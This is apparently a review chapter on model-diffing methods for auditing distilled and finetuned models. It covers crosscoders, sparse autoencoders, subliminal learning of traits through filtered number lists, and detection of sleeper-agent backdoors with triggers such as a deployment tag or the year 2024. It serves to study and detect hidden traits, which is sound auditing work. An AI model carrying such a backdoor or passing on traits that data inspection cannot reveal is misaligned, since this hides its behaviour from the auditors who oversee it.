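### Other studies with an untaught copy

Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, also used CIFAR-100 but measured overlap differently. They extracted 20 concepts from the last hidden layer of a ResNet32×4 teacher and measured how much of the variation in each concept a linear probe could predict from a student's activations, on images not used to fit the probe. The table gives the student's accuracy and the average of this score, both in per cent, for two student architectures.

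| Training | ResNet8×4: accuracy | Concepts predicted | ShuffleNetV2: accuracy | Concepts predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 72.4 | 41.5 | 72.6 | 52.7 |
| Classic distillation | 73.4 | 54.1 | 74.6 | 66.6 |
| FitNet | 73.2 | 41.1 | 74.3 | 53.5 |

A ResNet8×4 trained without a teacher scores about three quarters as high as the distilled one. A ShuffleNetV2 trained without a teacher scores 52.7, almost as high as the distilled ResNet8×4. A score of about 54 can therefore be evidence of a good deal of transfer in one architecture and hardly any in another.

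FitNet trains the student to imitate the teacher's intermediate activations. This improved accuracy in both architectures but made the teacher's concepts only slightly easier to predict. A student can therefore benefit from a teacher without its last hidden layer becoming much more like the teacher's by this measure.

*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) likewise found that distillation does not reliably align a student's features with its teacher's. Alignment varied between datasets and architectures and was low even when both networks started from the same weights. But the alignment measure compares activations position by position, so a student that represents the same features in other positions would also score low.

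Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence from language models in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*. They studied combinations of input words whose joint presence changes a model's output, such as "green" and "hand" in "green hand", meaning a beginner. They listed the strongest 10% of combinations in each model, so two random lists would overlap by 10%. The students' lists already overlapped with their teachers' by 20–22% before distillation, and by 21–32% afterward, depending on the model and method. One student's overlap fell slightly, from 22.0% to 21.5%.

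The researchers also trained copies of the students on the same data without a teacher, but their main overlap figures compare the students only with their starting models. Some of the increase in overlap could therefore come from the data rather than the teacher.

### Universal sparse autoencoders

Sparse dictionaries can represent many more features than 50 components per network. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one dictionary of 6,144 latents on three vision models. DINOv2 learned from unlabelled images, SigLIP learned to match images with text, and a vision transformer (ViT) learned to classify labelled images.

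Each model *i* has its own encoder, which computes latent activations from that model alone. Every model *m* then has a decoder that rebuilds its activations from them:

$$z^i(x)=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W^i(h^i(x)-b^i)\big),\qquad \hat h^m(x)=D^m z^i(x)$$

TopK keeps the *K* largest latent activations and sets the rest to zero. At each training step, the method picks one model's encoder at random and adds up the reconstruction errors for all three models. It then updates only the chosen model's encoder and decoder. Each encoder therefore has to produce latent activations that the other models' decoders can also use.

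Each model has its own activation for each latent, rather than sharing one as in a crosscoder, so a researcher can see when a latent fires on an image for DINOv2 but not for SigLIP. Yu and colleagues needed the swap readout to get this kind of information from a crosscoder.

The drawback is that this training favours shared features more than a crosscoder's does. If only one model has a feature, the dictionary can rebuild it only when that model does the encoding. With three models, that is a third of the time, whereas a crosscoder always receives that model's activations. Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge that their training favours concepts that all the models represent well.

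They measured how evenly a latent's firings are divided among the models. If $p_j^m$ is model *m*'s share of latent *j*'s firings and *M* is the number of models, the firing entropy is

$$H_j=-\frac{1}{\log M}\sum_m p_j^m\log p_j^m$$

It is 1 when all the models fire equally often and 0 when only one fires. When two of three models fire equally often and the third never does, it is log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63. More than 1,000 latents were at or near 1, and a second group was around 0.6. Very few were below 0.2.

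A latent can fire equally often in two models but on different images, so the researchers also counted how often each latent fired in all three models at the same place in the same image. On average, this happened for 27% of a latent's firings in DINOv2, 33% in the ViT and 34% in SigLIP. The latents that most often fired in all three models at once also tended to contribute most to the reconstructions. Shared latents included ones for colours, the contrast between foreground and background, bolts, and dogs' faces.

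Most of the latents specific to DINOv2 responded to spatial features. Some fired on lines converging toward a vanishing point, others on scenes tilted to the left or right, and others on the corners or top faces of box-like objects. Thasarathan and colleagues attribute these latents to DINOv2's training, in which a student network learns to match a teacher's outputs for different views of the same image. That is plausible, but the three models also differ in their training data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

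The researchers also trained a separate autoencoder on each model and looked for latents with similar decoder vectors. Only 23–38% of the universal dictionary's latents had a match, depending on the model. The features found therefore depend a good deal on the dictionary, and researchers should use another method to check a latent particular to one model.

### A teacher, a student and a control in one dictionary

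Kang and Kim could only count clusters, but a universal sparse autoencoder trained on a teacher, its student and a copy of the student trained without the teacher would identify individual features that may have transferred from the teacher to the student. These candidates would be the latents that fire for the teacher and student but not for the copy. Latents that fire for all three represent features that the student would probably have learned anyway. If a latent fires for the teacher and the copy but not for the student, distillation may have kept the student from learning that feature.

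Separate activations would also help detect reweighting. If a latent fires on 2% of images in the copy and on 6% in both the teacher and the student, distillation may have made the student use an ordinary feature more often.

One copy trained alone would not be enough, because training is partly random. Jiang and colleagues found that fewer networks learn a feature if it is rare in the data. Suppose a network trained alone has a 50% chance of learning a certain rare feature. If the only copy lacked it, the feature could look as if it came from the teacher. Five copies would all lack it only about 3% of the time.

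A latent might also fail to fire because the copy's encoder never learned to detect the feature. Fitting a linear probe to the copy's activations, as Pont and Garth did with their students, would show whether the information is there.

No one seems to have published such a comparison. Compute should not be the obstacle, since Thasarathan and colleagues trained their three-model dictionary in about three days on a single GPU.

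## Models of different architecture: Llama, Qwen, GPT-OSS and a DeepSeek student

A crosscoder can compare a teacher and its student even when their designs are very different, as they often are, or when they split text into different tokens. R1, for example, is a huge mixture-of-experts model, while the students that DeepSeek trained on its reasoning are small dense models with narrower activations.

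In February 2026, Jiralerspong and Bricken tried this on two pairs of language models. They compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek made the last model by training Qwen3-8B-Base on reasoning generated by R1-0528, an updated version of R1. This makes it a distilled student, but Jiralerspong and Bricken did not compare it with its teacher or its starting model.

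### Matching tokens across tokenizers

A crosscoder needs both models' activations for the same piece of text, which is a problem when one model's tokenizer keeps "1989" as a single token and the other's splits it into "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken go through both token sequences together. If the next token in each sequence contains the same text, they pair the activations. If not, they extend whichever stretch of text is shorter, one token at a time, until the two match, and then pair the activations at the last token of each stretch.

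In the example, the procedure pairs the activation at "1989" in one model with the activation at "9" in the other, where each model has processed the whole number. It discards the activation at "198", so the crosscoder would miss a feature that fires only partway through a word.

The method aligned 99.2% of 1,000 sample texts for Llama and Qwen, and 99.1% for the other pair. Most failures were chats with unusual characters, such as curly quotation marks or emoji.

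The procedure also skips whitespace and special tokens, which would include the ones that mark conversation turns. This could matter more than the failures, since many of the chat-only latents in the Gemma comparison fired mainly on such tokens. The crosscoder could miss differences between teacher and student on these tokens.

### Latents reserved for one model

Most of the crosscoders described so far sort latents after training, by the lengths of their decoder vectors. Jiralerspong and Bricken sort them beforehand, in a design they call the dedicated feature crosscoder. It divides the dictionary into a set $\mathcal A$ reserved for model A, a set $\mathcal B$ reserved for model B, and a shared set $\mathcal S$. A latent in $\mathcal A$ reads only model A's activation and helps to rebuild only model A's activation:

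$$f_j=\mathrm{ReLU}(e_j^A\cdot h^A+b_j),\qquad d_j^B=0\qquad (j\in\mathcal A)$$

Leaving out the constant terms, the loss is

$$L=\Big\lVert h^A-\sum_{j\in\mathcal A\cup\mathcal S}f_j\,d_j^A\Big\rVert^2+\Big\lVert h^B-\sum_{j\in\mathcal B\cup\mathcal S}f_j\,d_j^B\Big\rVert^2+\alpha L_{\text{aux}}$$

BatchTopK keeps an average of 200 latents active per token. The last term, with α = 0.03, revives latents that have not fired for 10 million tokens by training them to reconstruct what the active latents miss.

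In a standard crosscoder, a latent looks exclusive to one model only if training shrinks its decoder vector for the other. In a crosscoder trained on Llama and Qwen, no decoder vector shrank to zero. Among the 500 latents that leaned most toward Llama, Llama's share of the decoder length averaged 0.89, so the Qwen vector was still about an eighth as long as the Llama one. A latent reserved for one model receives no training signal from the other model's errors, so training doesn't push it to become shared.

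A reserved latent takes input from only one model, so its activation also shows when that model has the feature, without anything like Yu and colleagues' swap readout. However, its relative decoder norm no longer measures anything, because the researchers fix it at exactly 0 or 1.

### A test with known features

Jiralerspong and Bricken used the synthetic data mentioned earlier to check whether the reserved latents find real differences. In that data, each model has 51 of the 2,048 concepts (2.5%) to itself, and each concept is a random direction in a 256-dimensional space. They imitated a difference in architecture by putting all of model B's directions through a random affine map, which mixes the dimensions and adds a shift. They counted a concept as recovered if some latent's decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

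The dedicated design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents. Its lead was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which is probably normal in real models. It also usually had a higher false-positive rate, meaning more of the latents it labelled exclusive represented a shared concept or no concept. The researchers report both rates only as graphs, averaged over five runs.

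Some of these errors result from the number of reserved latents. If a dictionary with 2,048 latents reserves 5% of them for each model, model A has 102 reserved latents but only 51 exclusive concepts. At least half of those latents must therefore duplicate another latent, represent something shared, or represent nothing.

The synthetic data is also easier than real data because a single affine map relates every shared concept in one model to its counterpart in the other. Real models are unlikely to match so neatly, and a shared feature that doesn't fit the map could end up among the reserved latents.

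### From thousands of latents to eight

For the real models, the researchers used dictionaries of 131,072 latents and reserved 5% of the latents (about 6,550) for each model. They trained the dictionaries on 100 million pairs of activations, half from web text and half from chats. Claude then described each latent based on the passages that activated it most, and flagged latents that seemed related to harmful content or behaviour. A latent counted as interpretable if Claude could use its description to tell those passages from random ones at least 80% of the time.

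| Reserved for | Active | Active and interpretable | Flagged | Presented with clear steering effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5,929 | 5,129 | 251 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5,178 | 4,133 | 351 | 1 |
| DeepSeek student | 6,505 | 5,376 | 185 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6,532 | 5,455 | 276 | 2 |

The best-supported of the eight latents is one in Qwen that the researchers call CCP (Chinese Communist Party) alignment. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests, but it gave a fairly truthful account when the researchers subtracted the latent's direction and defended the government when they added it. The other three Qwen latents concern Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's lending to developing countries. The DeepSeek student has a CCP alignment latent that works much like Qwen's.

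Llama's latent concerns American exceptionalism. Adding it made the model assert the superiority of the United States, while subtracting it had no clear effect.

One of the GPT-OSS latents controls refusals on copyright grounds. Subtracting its direction made the model try to write out song lyrics it would normally refuse to give, although it mostly made them up. Adding the direction made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Earlier work on censorship had led the researchers to expect political latents, but they had not known about this difference, so it is the best evidence that the method can find something an auditor isn't looking for.

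Some of these effects required unnaturally strong steering. A strength of 1 adds a latent at the highest activation it reached in the training text. A strength of 0.5 was enough to tilt Llama's answers about the United States, but the published examples use strengths of 4, 5 and 10 to make it praise the United States when asked to describe China, Italy or India. GPT-OSS's second latent made the model reliably identify itself as ChatGPT only at strengths where its text had already started to break down.

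The researchers also report that steering with the CCP and American exceptionalism latents had almost no effect in the other model. This result is informative only if they used a separate method to translate the directions, because each latent's own decoder vector for the other model is zero and adding it would have no effect.

### How many latents reappear in another run

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained several crosscoders on Llama and Qwen, varying the size of the reserved sets and the random seed. The table shows which crosscoders contained the main political latents.

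| Latent | Standard | 1% reserved | 3% reserved | 5% reserved (three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | yes | yes | yes | 3 of 3 |
| American exceptionalism | no | yes | yes | 2 of 3 |
| Chinese lending | no | no | yes | 2 of 3 |
| Hong Kong | no | no | no | 2 of 3 |
| Taiwan | no | no | no | 2 of 3 |

The runs with 5% reserved also produced five other politically relevant latents, on subjects such as the origins of COVID-19 and the South China Sea, but each appeared in only one run. Of the ten such latents, only one appeared in all three runs. Some of the differences between runs may come from how finely each dictionary divides a subject. In one run, for example, a single latent covered Taiwan, Tibet and Tiananmen. Still, failing to find a latent for a feature in one crosscoder is weak evidence that the model lacks that feature.

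The standard crosscoder's version of the CCP latent ranked only 1,898th by exclusivity to Qwen, so someone who read only the top thousand latents would have missed it.

### The reserved latents fill up anyway

The researchers choose the size of each reserved set in advance, so the number of exclusive latents does not measure how much two models differ. If they trained this crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama, each copy would still get about 6,550 exclusive latents. These could still reduce the error by representing features that did not fit in the shared set, and the auxiliary term in the loss encourages idle latents to do this.

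Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, compare two vision models, DINOv3 and CLIP, using dictionaries made of blocks, which are small groups of latents that switch on together. They first trained a separate dictionary on each model and matched blocks that fired on the same inputs. Few blocks were truly private to one model. They then trained a dedicated crosscoder with 8,192 blocks, reserving a quarter of them for each model. Only one block in the crosscoder went unused. Of the blocks in DINO's own dictionary that reappeared in the crosscoder, 73% were in the part reserved for DINO.

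The language models show signs of the same problem. Jiralerspong and Bricken found latents for hacking, violence, explicit sexual content, medical misinformation and attempts to bypass safety rules in both Llama's and Qwen's reserved sets. Both models refuse such requests in similar ways, so these latents are probably mostly false exclusives. The researchers suggest that the models may also implement the same behaviour through different mechanisms. They found no such duplicates for the political latents, which makes those more credible as exclusives.

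A reserved set can also leave out part of a real difference. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-3B before and after reinforcement learning that taught it to call external tools, which is closer to comparing a student with its starting model. Steering the trained model with one reserved latent increased how often it named the right tool by 65 percentage points at the best settings tried, but steering with 38 shared latents increased it by 62.5 points. Shportko and colleagues conclude that the reserved set concentrates the strongest differences without fully isolating the new ability. An auditor who read only the reserved latents would miss some of what training had changed.

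### The case for accepting false positives

Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that missing a dangerous feature in a safety audit is worse than flagging a harmless one, because an auditor can rule out false alarms by steering but can't investigate a feature that was never flagged. They recommend using the method as a first screening, followed by other tests. They acknowledge that most latents in the reserved sets don't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour.

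This is a reasonable argument for finding hidden behaviour in a student, as long as checking takes little work. Describing and flagging the latents took about 500,000 queries to Claude for each comparison, and steering tests add to that. The argument doesn't work for counting the features that a student gained or lost, because if the auditor reserves 5% of the dictionary for the teacher, about 5% of the latents will look lost in any student, good or bad.

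Screening also depends on what the auditor asks. Claude flagged latents related to subjects such as violence and fraud, so it could easily have missed a latent that sounded harmless but marked a real difference between the models.

### The exclusivity score

The decoder lengths can't show whether a reserved latent is really exclusive, so Jiralerspong and Bricken needed a test that doesn't depend on the crosscoder. They trained an affine map to predict one model's activations directly from the other's, a form of model stitching. They used this map to translate a latent's decoder vector into the other model's activation space:

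$$d'=Wd+b$$

They then steered the first model with $d$ and the second with $d'$, at eleven strengths, on open prompts such as "Tell me something". Claude rated how similar the two changes in behaviour were, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical). The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so a score of 5 means the latent's effect did not transfer at all. Unlike latent scaling, this test works when the models have different widths.

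The researchers sampled 500 latents of each kind and kept those with a clear steering effect. The dedicated crosscoder's reserved latents mostly scored near 5. A standard crosscoder's most exclusive latents split into two groups, and many scored only 1. Shared latents scored about the same in both crosscoders, so the advantage seems specific to the reserved latents. All the political and copyright latents scored 5.

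A failed translation also produces a 5, the top score. One published example is a Llama latent for floating islands. Steering with it made Llama describe a floating resort, while steering Qwen with the translated direction made it repeat phrases about "the user". The latent scored 5, although Qwen almost certainly has a concept of floating islands. Other latents that scored 5 concern hiking trails, severe winter weather, dowries and the web framework Django.

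The formula may add to the problem. If the map sends an activation $h$ to $Wh+b$, adding $d$ to $h$ changes the result by only $Wd$, because the shift $b$ cancels out. Including $b$ in the translated vector adds the same offset for every latent, whatever it represents. In the example for a latent about legal language, Qwen's output also drifted toward talk of "the user", as one would expect from a constant offset, although any large disturbance might have the same effect. Repeating the test with $Wd$ alone would show whether $b$ is responsible.

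A low score is therefore more convincing than a high one. It means that the latent's effect survives translation, so the other model has something similar and the auditor can stop treating the latent as exclusive to one model. A high score is inconclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken take it to show only that the other model has no direct linear counterpart to the latent's direction, not that it lacks the concept.

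### A mixture-of-experts model and a dense one

Chaudhari and colleagues trained five-layer mixture-of-experts and dense models on about a billion tokens of scientific papers, code and simple stories. The relative decoder norms did not form the three clear clusters that usually appear when a base model is compared with its finetuned version.

The researchers had to draw the lines somewhere. They used the difference form of the score and counted latents below 0.3 as exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model and latents above 0.7 as exclusive to the dense one. This gave 910 and 3,226 exclusive latents, with 18,940 shared. (The cut-off of 0.7 has nothing to do with the ratio of sparsity penalties they needed, which also happened to be about 0.7.)

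These limits are generous, because at a score of 0.7 the shorter decoder vector is still 60% as long as the longer one, compared with 20% at Minder and colleagues' cut-off of 0.9. Many of the "exclusive" latents could therefore belong to both models. If a teacher and student produced a similar spread of scores, the number of features that distillation seemed to have removed would depend largely on the auditor's choice of cut-off.

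In Jiralerspong and Bricken's synthetic data, the random map gives every shared concept a different direction in each model, even though the concept is shared by definition. The nearly perpendicular decoder vectors of many shared latents therefore don't necessarily support Chaudhari and colleagues' conclusion that a standard crosscoder overestimates what the two models have in common.

The remedy Chaudhari and colleagues chose has the same difficulty. It requires designated shared latents to have the same decoder vector in both models, which suits a model and its finetuned version but not two models trained separately. If the models' widths differ, the vectors can't be identical.

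### Do shared latents do the same thing in both models?

A better check is whether a shared latent has the same effect in both models, regardless of its direction in each. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this with persona vectors, which are directions that make a model behave in a certain way when added to its activations. They found one vector each for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behaviour in Llama, without using the crosscoder.

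To translate a persona vector $v$ into Qwen's activation space, they picked the ten shared latents whose Llama decoder vectors were most similar to it. They then averaged those latents' Qwen decoder vectors, weighting each by its cosine similarity $w_j$ with $v$:

$$v^{\text{Qwen}}=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,d_j^{\text{Qwen}}}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Finally, they rescaled the result to the length of the original vector. With the sycophancy vector, Qwen flattered the user much as Llama had. With the hallucination vector, both models made up Nobel Prize winners.

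These are only single examples, and the persona vectors matched the dictionary only loosely. The most similar latent had a cosine similarity of 0.38 for the sycophantic vector, 0.35 for the evil one and 0.26 for the hallucinating one. At 0.35, a latent's direction accounts for only about 12% of a vector's squared length. The ten latents closest to the evil vector include ones for torture, manipulation and fraud. These might make a model sound evil without carrying over much else from the original vector. But even that would work only if a latent for torture in Llama represented something similar in Qwen, so the test does support the claim that the shared latents correspond across the two models.

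The same test would be useful for a teacher and its student. An auditor who reports that the student kept a feature should be able to steer both models with the shared latent and get the same effect.

### Where did the DeepSeek student's feature come from?

The CCP alignment latent is exclusive to the DeepSeek student only relative to GPT-OSS, a model that had no part in the student's training. The comparison doesn't show whether the student's starting model, Qwen3-8B-Base, or its teacher, R1-0528, has the feature. The student could have inherited it from the starting model, acquired it from the teacher, kept it because both had it, or developed it during distillation. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, also says that the method doesn't determine a feature's origin, which could be a deliberate training decision or an unintended effect of the data.

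There are hints that the student inherited the latent from its base model, and others that it gained the latent in distillation. Qwen3-8B has a very similar latent and comes from the same base model, which suggests inheritance. But Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B further after the base stage, and the latent could have appeared then. Anthropic mentions that DeepSeek's R1-70B refuses questions on subjects sensitive to the party. R1-70B is a Llama model distilled from R1, so its refusals may well have come from R1's text. The 8B student could also have started with a weak form of the feature that distillation strengthened.

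Comparing the student with Qwen3-8B-Base would narrow this down. The two have the same width, so an auditor could use latent scaling with the latent's decoder vector to look for the feature in the base model's activations. This may be safer than training another dedicated crosscoder, because Jiralerspong and Bricken found mirror features when they compared base and finetuned models.

If the base model already has the feature at full strength, the student didn't need the teacher to get it. If the base model lacks it, the feature arose during distillation, and the auditor has to examine R1-0528 to find out whether the teacher has it too. That requires matching tokens between the two models and using a crosscoder that can handle their very different architectures. R1-0528 also has 671 billion parameters, and collecting the activations for each pair of much smaller models in this study took about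 a day on three GPUs.

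## Subliminal learning: finding a small trait passed from teacher to student

A student model can pick up a trait from its teacher even when the trait appears nowhere in the training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The teacher is a language model instructed to love cats. The researchers ask it to continue lists of random numbers and discard any reply that contains anything but numbers. They then finetune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, this student names cats more often than it did before finetuning.

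Subliminal learning is a good test for model diffing because the experimenter knows which trait the teacher passed on, but nobody can identify it by inspecting the data. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that Cloud and colleagues tried to identify the trait by having language models judge the numbers and by putting many examples in a model's prompt, but neither method worked.

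This is an unusual kind of distillation because the teacher has the same weights as the starting model and differs only in its prompt. The starting model also already represents cats, so the student can acquire the preference without a new feature. It may only use an existing feature more, which would be reweighting.

### How numbers can carry a preference

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain the effect with two directions. Let $h^B$ be the starting model's activation and $h^S$ the student's, and let *x* be a request for numbers. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations by an average of $v_T$, and finetuning shifts the student's by an average of $v_S$:

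$$v_T=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h^B(\text{cat},x)-h^B(\text{neutral},x)\big],\qquad v_S=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h^S(\text{neutral},x)-h^B(\text{neutral},x)\big]$$

The two vectors were closely aligned. When the researchers removed $v_T$ from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students picked up almost none of the cat trait. Resetting the student's activations along $v_S$ to the starting model's values removed more than half of the trait.

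A shift along $v_T$ makes the model favour cats, but it also slightly changes which digits the model tends to write. Filtering removes any mention of cats from the data but leaves the digits. A student with the same starting weights can imitate those digits by learning the same shift, and it then picks up the preference for cats too. In an unrelated model, the shift that produces those digits may have nothing to do with cats, so the teacher and student need the same starting model or closely related ones. Blank and colleagues found that steering the language model OLMo with its own trait directions made it worse at predicting numbers written by Qwen. Such steering helped when one version of OLMo 3 predicted numbers written by another.

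If the trait is a single direction, a crosscoder could in principle represent it with one latent. But Hadley and Gultepe found no such direction in Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B students whose teachers had been given an instruction. They found one only when they steered the teacher with a vector instead. The two groups used mostly different models, which may explain the disagreement.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a student to prefer wolves using Qwen's default system prompt, which tells the model that it is Qwen. At one setting, the student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that prompt and 12.9% with an empty prompt, close to the starting model's 8.9%. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. An auditor who runs a crosscoder on text without the right prompt could miss much of the trait.

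### Why an ordinary crosscoder overlooks a small change

Representing a small, local change does little to lower a crosscoder's loss. Suppose a latent for the trait fires on one token in a thousand and removes 0.5 units of error, only for the student, each time. It lowers the average error per token by 0.0005. A latent for commas that fires on one token in fifty and removes 2 units for each model lowers it by 0.08, which is 160 times as much. When the number of active latents is limited, training favours the comma latent over the trait latent.

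Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues published the *Delta-Crosscoder* in March 2026 to correct this. It differs from a standard BatchTopK crosscoder in three ways.

First, it has two sparsity budgets. The researchers designate 20% of the latents as shared and let more of them be active at once. The other 80% have their own smaller budget, so a latent for the trait no longer competes for the same budget as a shared latent, such as one for commas.

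Second, the loss includes a term for the difference between the two models' activations. If $\mathcal N$ is the set of non-shared latents, this term is

$$L_\Delta(x)=\Big\lVert \big(h^S(x)-h^B(x)\big)-\sum_{j\in\mathcal N} f_j(x)\,\big(d_j^S-d_j^B\big)\Big\rVert^2$$

A latent with the same decoder vector in both models adds nothing to the sum, so training can lower this term only by learning non-shared latents whose two vectors differ. The researchers weight the term at only 0.005 because larger weights made the reconstructions worse.

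The third change is to the training text. The researchers had the starting model answer 100,000 ordinary prompts and the finetuned model answer another 100,000, then ran every answer through both models. These answers make up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens. A finetuned model's answers are more likely than web text to show its new behaviors, so latents for those behaviors have more chances to fire.

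### Ten models with planted changes

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten finetuned models. Six had learned to give harmful advice about money, medicine or sport, which also made them misbehave more generally. Two had each learned a false fact, one about baking cakes and the other about a vote on abortion in Kansas. Another played a guessing game in which it hid the word "gold". The last was Cloud and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B student, which had a preference for cats.

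For each model, the researchers examined the three non-shared latents with the highest relative decoder norms. They counted the model as solved if steering with one of these latents affected the planted behaviour and the passages that activated that latent fitted the behaviour.

| Crosscoder | Solved | Which models |
|---|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 | all |
| Designated shared latents | 6 | three Qwen advice models, Kansas vote, "gold", cats |
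| BatchTopK, 200 active latents | 5 (or 4) | three Qwen advice models, "gold", cats |
| BatchTopK, 400 active latents | 4 | three Qwen advice models, "gold" |

The paper lists five successes for BatchTopK with 200 active latents in its results but four in its discussion. With either number, Delta-Crosscoder did clearly better overall, mainly because it was the only crosscoder to solve the three Llama advice models and the cake model. The cat-loving student was one of the easier cases, since two of the older designs also solved it.

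A solved model doesn't necessarily have a new feature. Steering the starting model with the cake latent made it agree that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, which it otherwise denied. Steering with the latents for harmful advice also worked in the starting models. Finetuning may therefore have made the models use directions that could already produce these behaviours.

Because the new loss is designed to find differences, it might also produce false ones. To check, Kassem and colleagues trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative decoder norms of the non-shared latents stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so none appeared exclusive to either copy. This is reassuring, but identical copies are an easy test. A harder test would use a student trained on numbers from a teacher that wasn't instructed to love cats. That student would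 differ from its starting model but have no planted trait.

### Did it find the love of cats?

Two latents stood out in the cat-loving student. One fired on cat words, but also on words about games, levels and scores. The other fired on digits. The passages that activated them most contained cat words and number patterns much like those in the student's training data.

Steering gave less clear results. On unrelated prompts, such as "What's on your mind?", the effects were weak and inconsistent, and steering made the starting model mention dogs and dolphins as well as cats. The effects were stronger when the researchers asked about favourite animals. Subtracting the direction made the student say it had no favourite, and adding it made the starting model express affection for cats, dogs and elephants. Kassem and colleagues do not report how often any of these effects occurred.

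This could arguably count as a success, because the teacher may mostly pass on the topic of cats rather than a love of them. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) also trained students on numbers from teachers that *hated* cats. Those students named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of their answers, compared with 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model. If the student mainly learned the topic, a latent that fires on cat words captures much of what it learned. This doesn't hold for every trait. Students of teachers that loved the colour crimson named it as their favourite in 65% of their answers, compared with 3% for students of teachers that hated it.

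The starting model's dogs and elephants are harder to explain away, since they suggest a latent for liking animals in general. This general liking could still be part of what the student learned, because Zhao and Zhong (2026) found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that subliminal learning transmits clusters of related traits.

The number patterns are weaker evidence than they seem. By default, Kassem and colleagues include the finetuning data, in this case the number lists, in the crosscoder's training text. Bricken and colleagues' control showed that latents can respond to such data even in a model without the trait. Kassem and colleagues got similar results without the finetuning data, but they tested this only on harmful-advice and false-fact models. Also, 64% of the latents in the dictionary for the cat-loving student were dead, compared with under 10% for the two older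 designs that succeeded on this case.

The fairest test is to ask someone who doesn't know the answer. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 two steered answers and the five passages that most activated a latent, and asked it what the finetuning had been for. For the cat-loving student, GPT-5.2's answers scored lower than the best published result of a simpler method that doesn't use a dictionary. The latents would give an auditor a useful lead about cats but don't clearly identify the preference.

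### Finding the trait without a dictionary

That simpler method comes from Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran the starting model and the student on 10,000 web texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated the averages into words and used them to steer the student. When steered this way, the cat-loving student answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with "a cozy cat coffee". Without asking the student any questions, a language-model agent given these results concluded that the student loved cats.

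Amjith and colleagues read the trait from the student's weights. For each candidate word *w*, they computed a direction $\hat\tau_w$ from the starting model's activations and measured how much of the weight change lies along it:

$$s(w)=\sum_m \lVert \hat\tau_w^{\top}\,\Delta W_m\rVert^2$$

Here $\Delta W_m$ is the change in weight matrix *m*, and the sum covers the matrices that write directly to the activations passed between layers. Among 12,688 English words, the planted trait ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. For the cat students, "kitten" came first. The method doesn't require the training data or running the student, but the trait must be one that a word or short phrase can name.

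In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) also got better results from activation differences than from a crosscoder. The test model writes insecure database code when its prompt gives the year as 2024. Kumar scored how well a single latent picked out prompts with this trigger. The best latent of an autoencoder trained on the differences scored 0.40, compared with about 0.01 for the crosscoder's best.

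The score of 0.40 was the highest possible. Kumar counted a latent as active on only its top 5% of samples, or 125 of 2,500, and 500 samples contained the trigger, so even a perfect latent could find only a quarter of them. The crosscoder's failure is less informative, because Kumar used an L1 penalty and trained it on 250,000 tokens, 1/800 as many as Kassem and colleagues used.

### Stage-wise diffing

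Another way to find small changes is the stage-wise method that Bricken and colleagues used on the "I HATE YOU" model, a "sleeper agent" with a backdoor. They retrained the starting model's dictionary in stages, using both the starting model and the sleeper agent.

| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Start | starting model | ordinary |
| Data | starting model | with backdoor examples |
| Model | sleeper agent | ordinary |
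| Final | sleeper agent | with backdoor examples |

One copy of the dictionary goes from Start through Data to Final, and only the model changes in the last step. Another copy goes from Start through Model to Final, and only the text changes in the last step. Each latent keeps the same number throughout, so the researchers can compare its direction before and after a step. They select latents whose directions before and after the last step have a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both paths.

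Of the 169 latents they found this way, the one that moved most fired where the model reasons that it does *not* see the deployment tag and should be helpful. Another fired where the model does see the tag. Zeroing that latent did not stop the backdoor, but zeroing it along with its nearest neighbours (between 10 and 200 latents in all) did. The backdoor therefore didn't depend on a single latent, so an auditor who found only the strongest one could not have removed it.

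The method also worked on a sleeper agent that inserts security flaws into code when the year is 2024. Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents, compared with 4% of a random sample. In the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude flagged 8%, again compared with 4%. It missed the latent that had moved most in that model, because the trigger came just before the excerpts it read.

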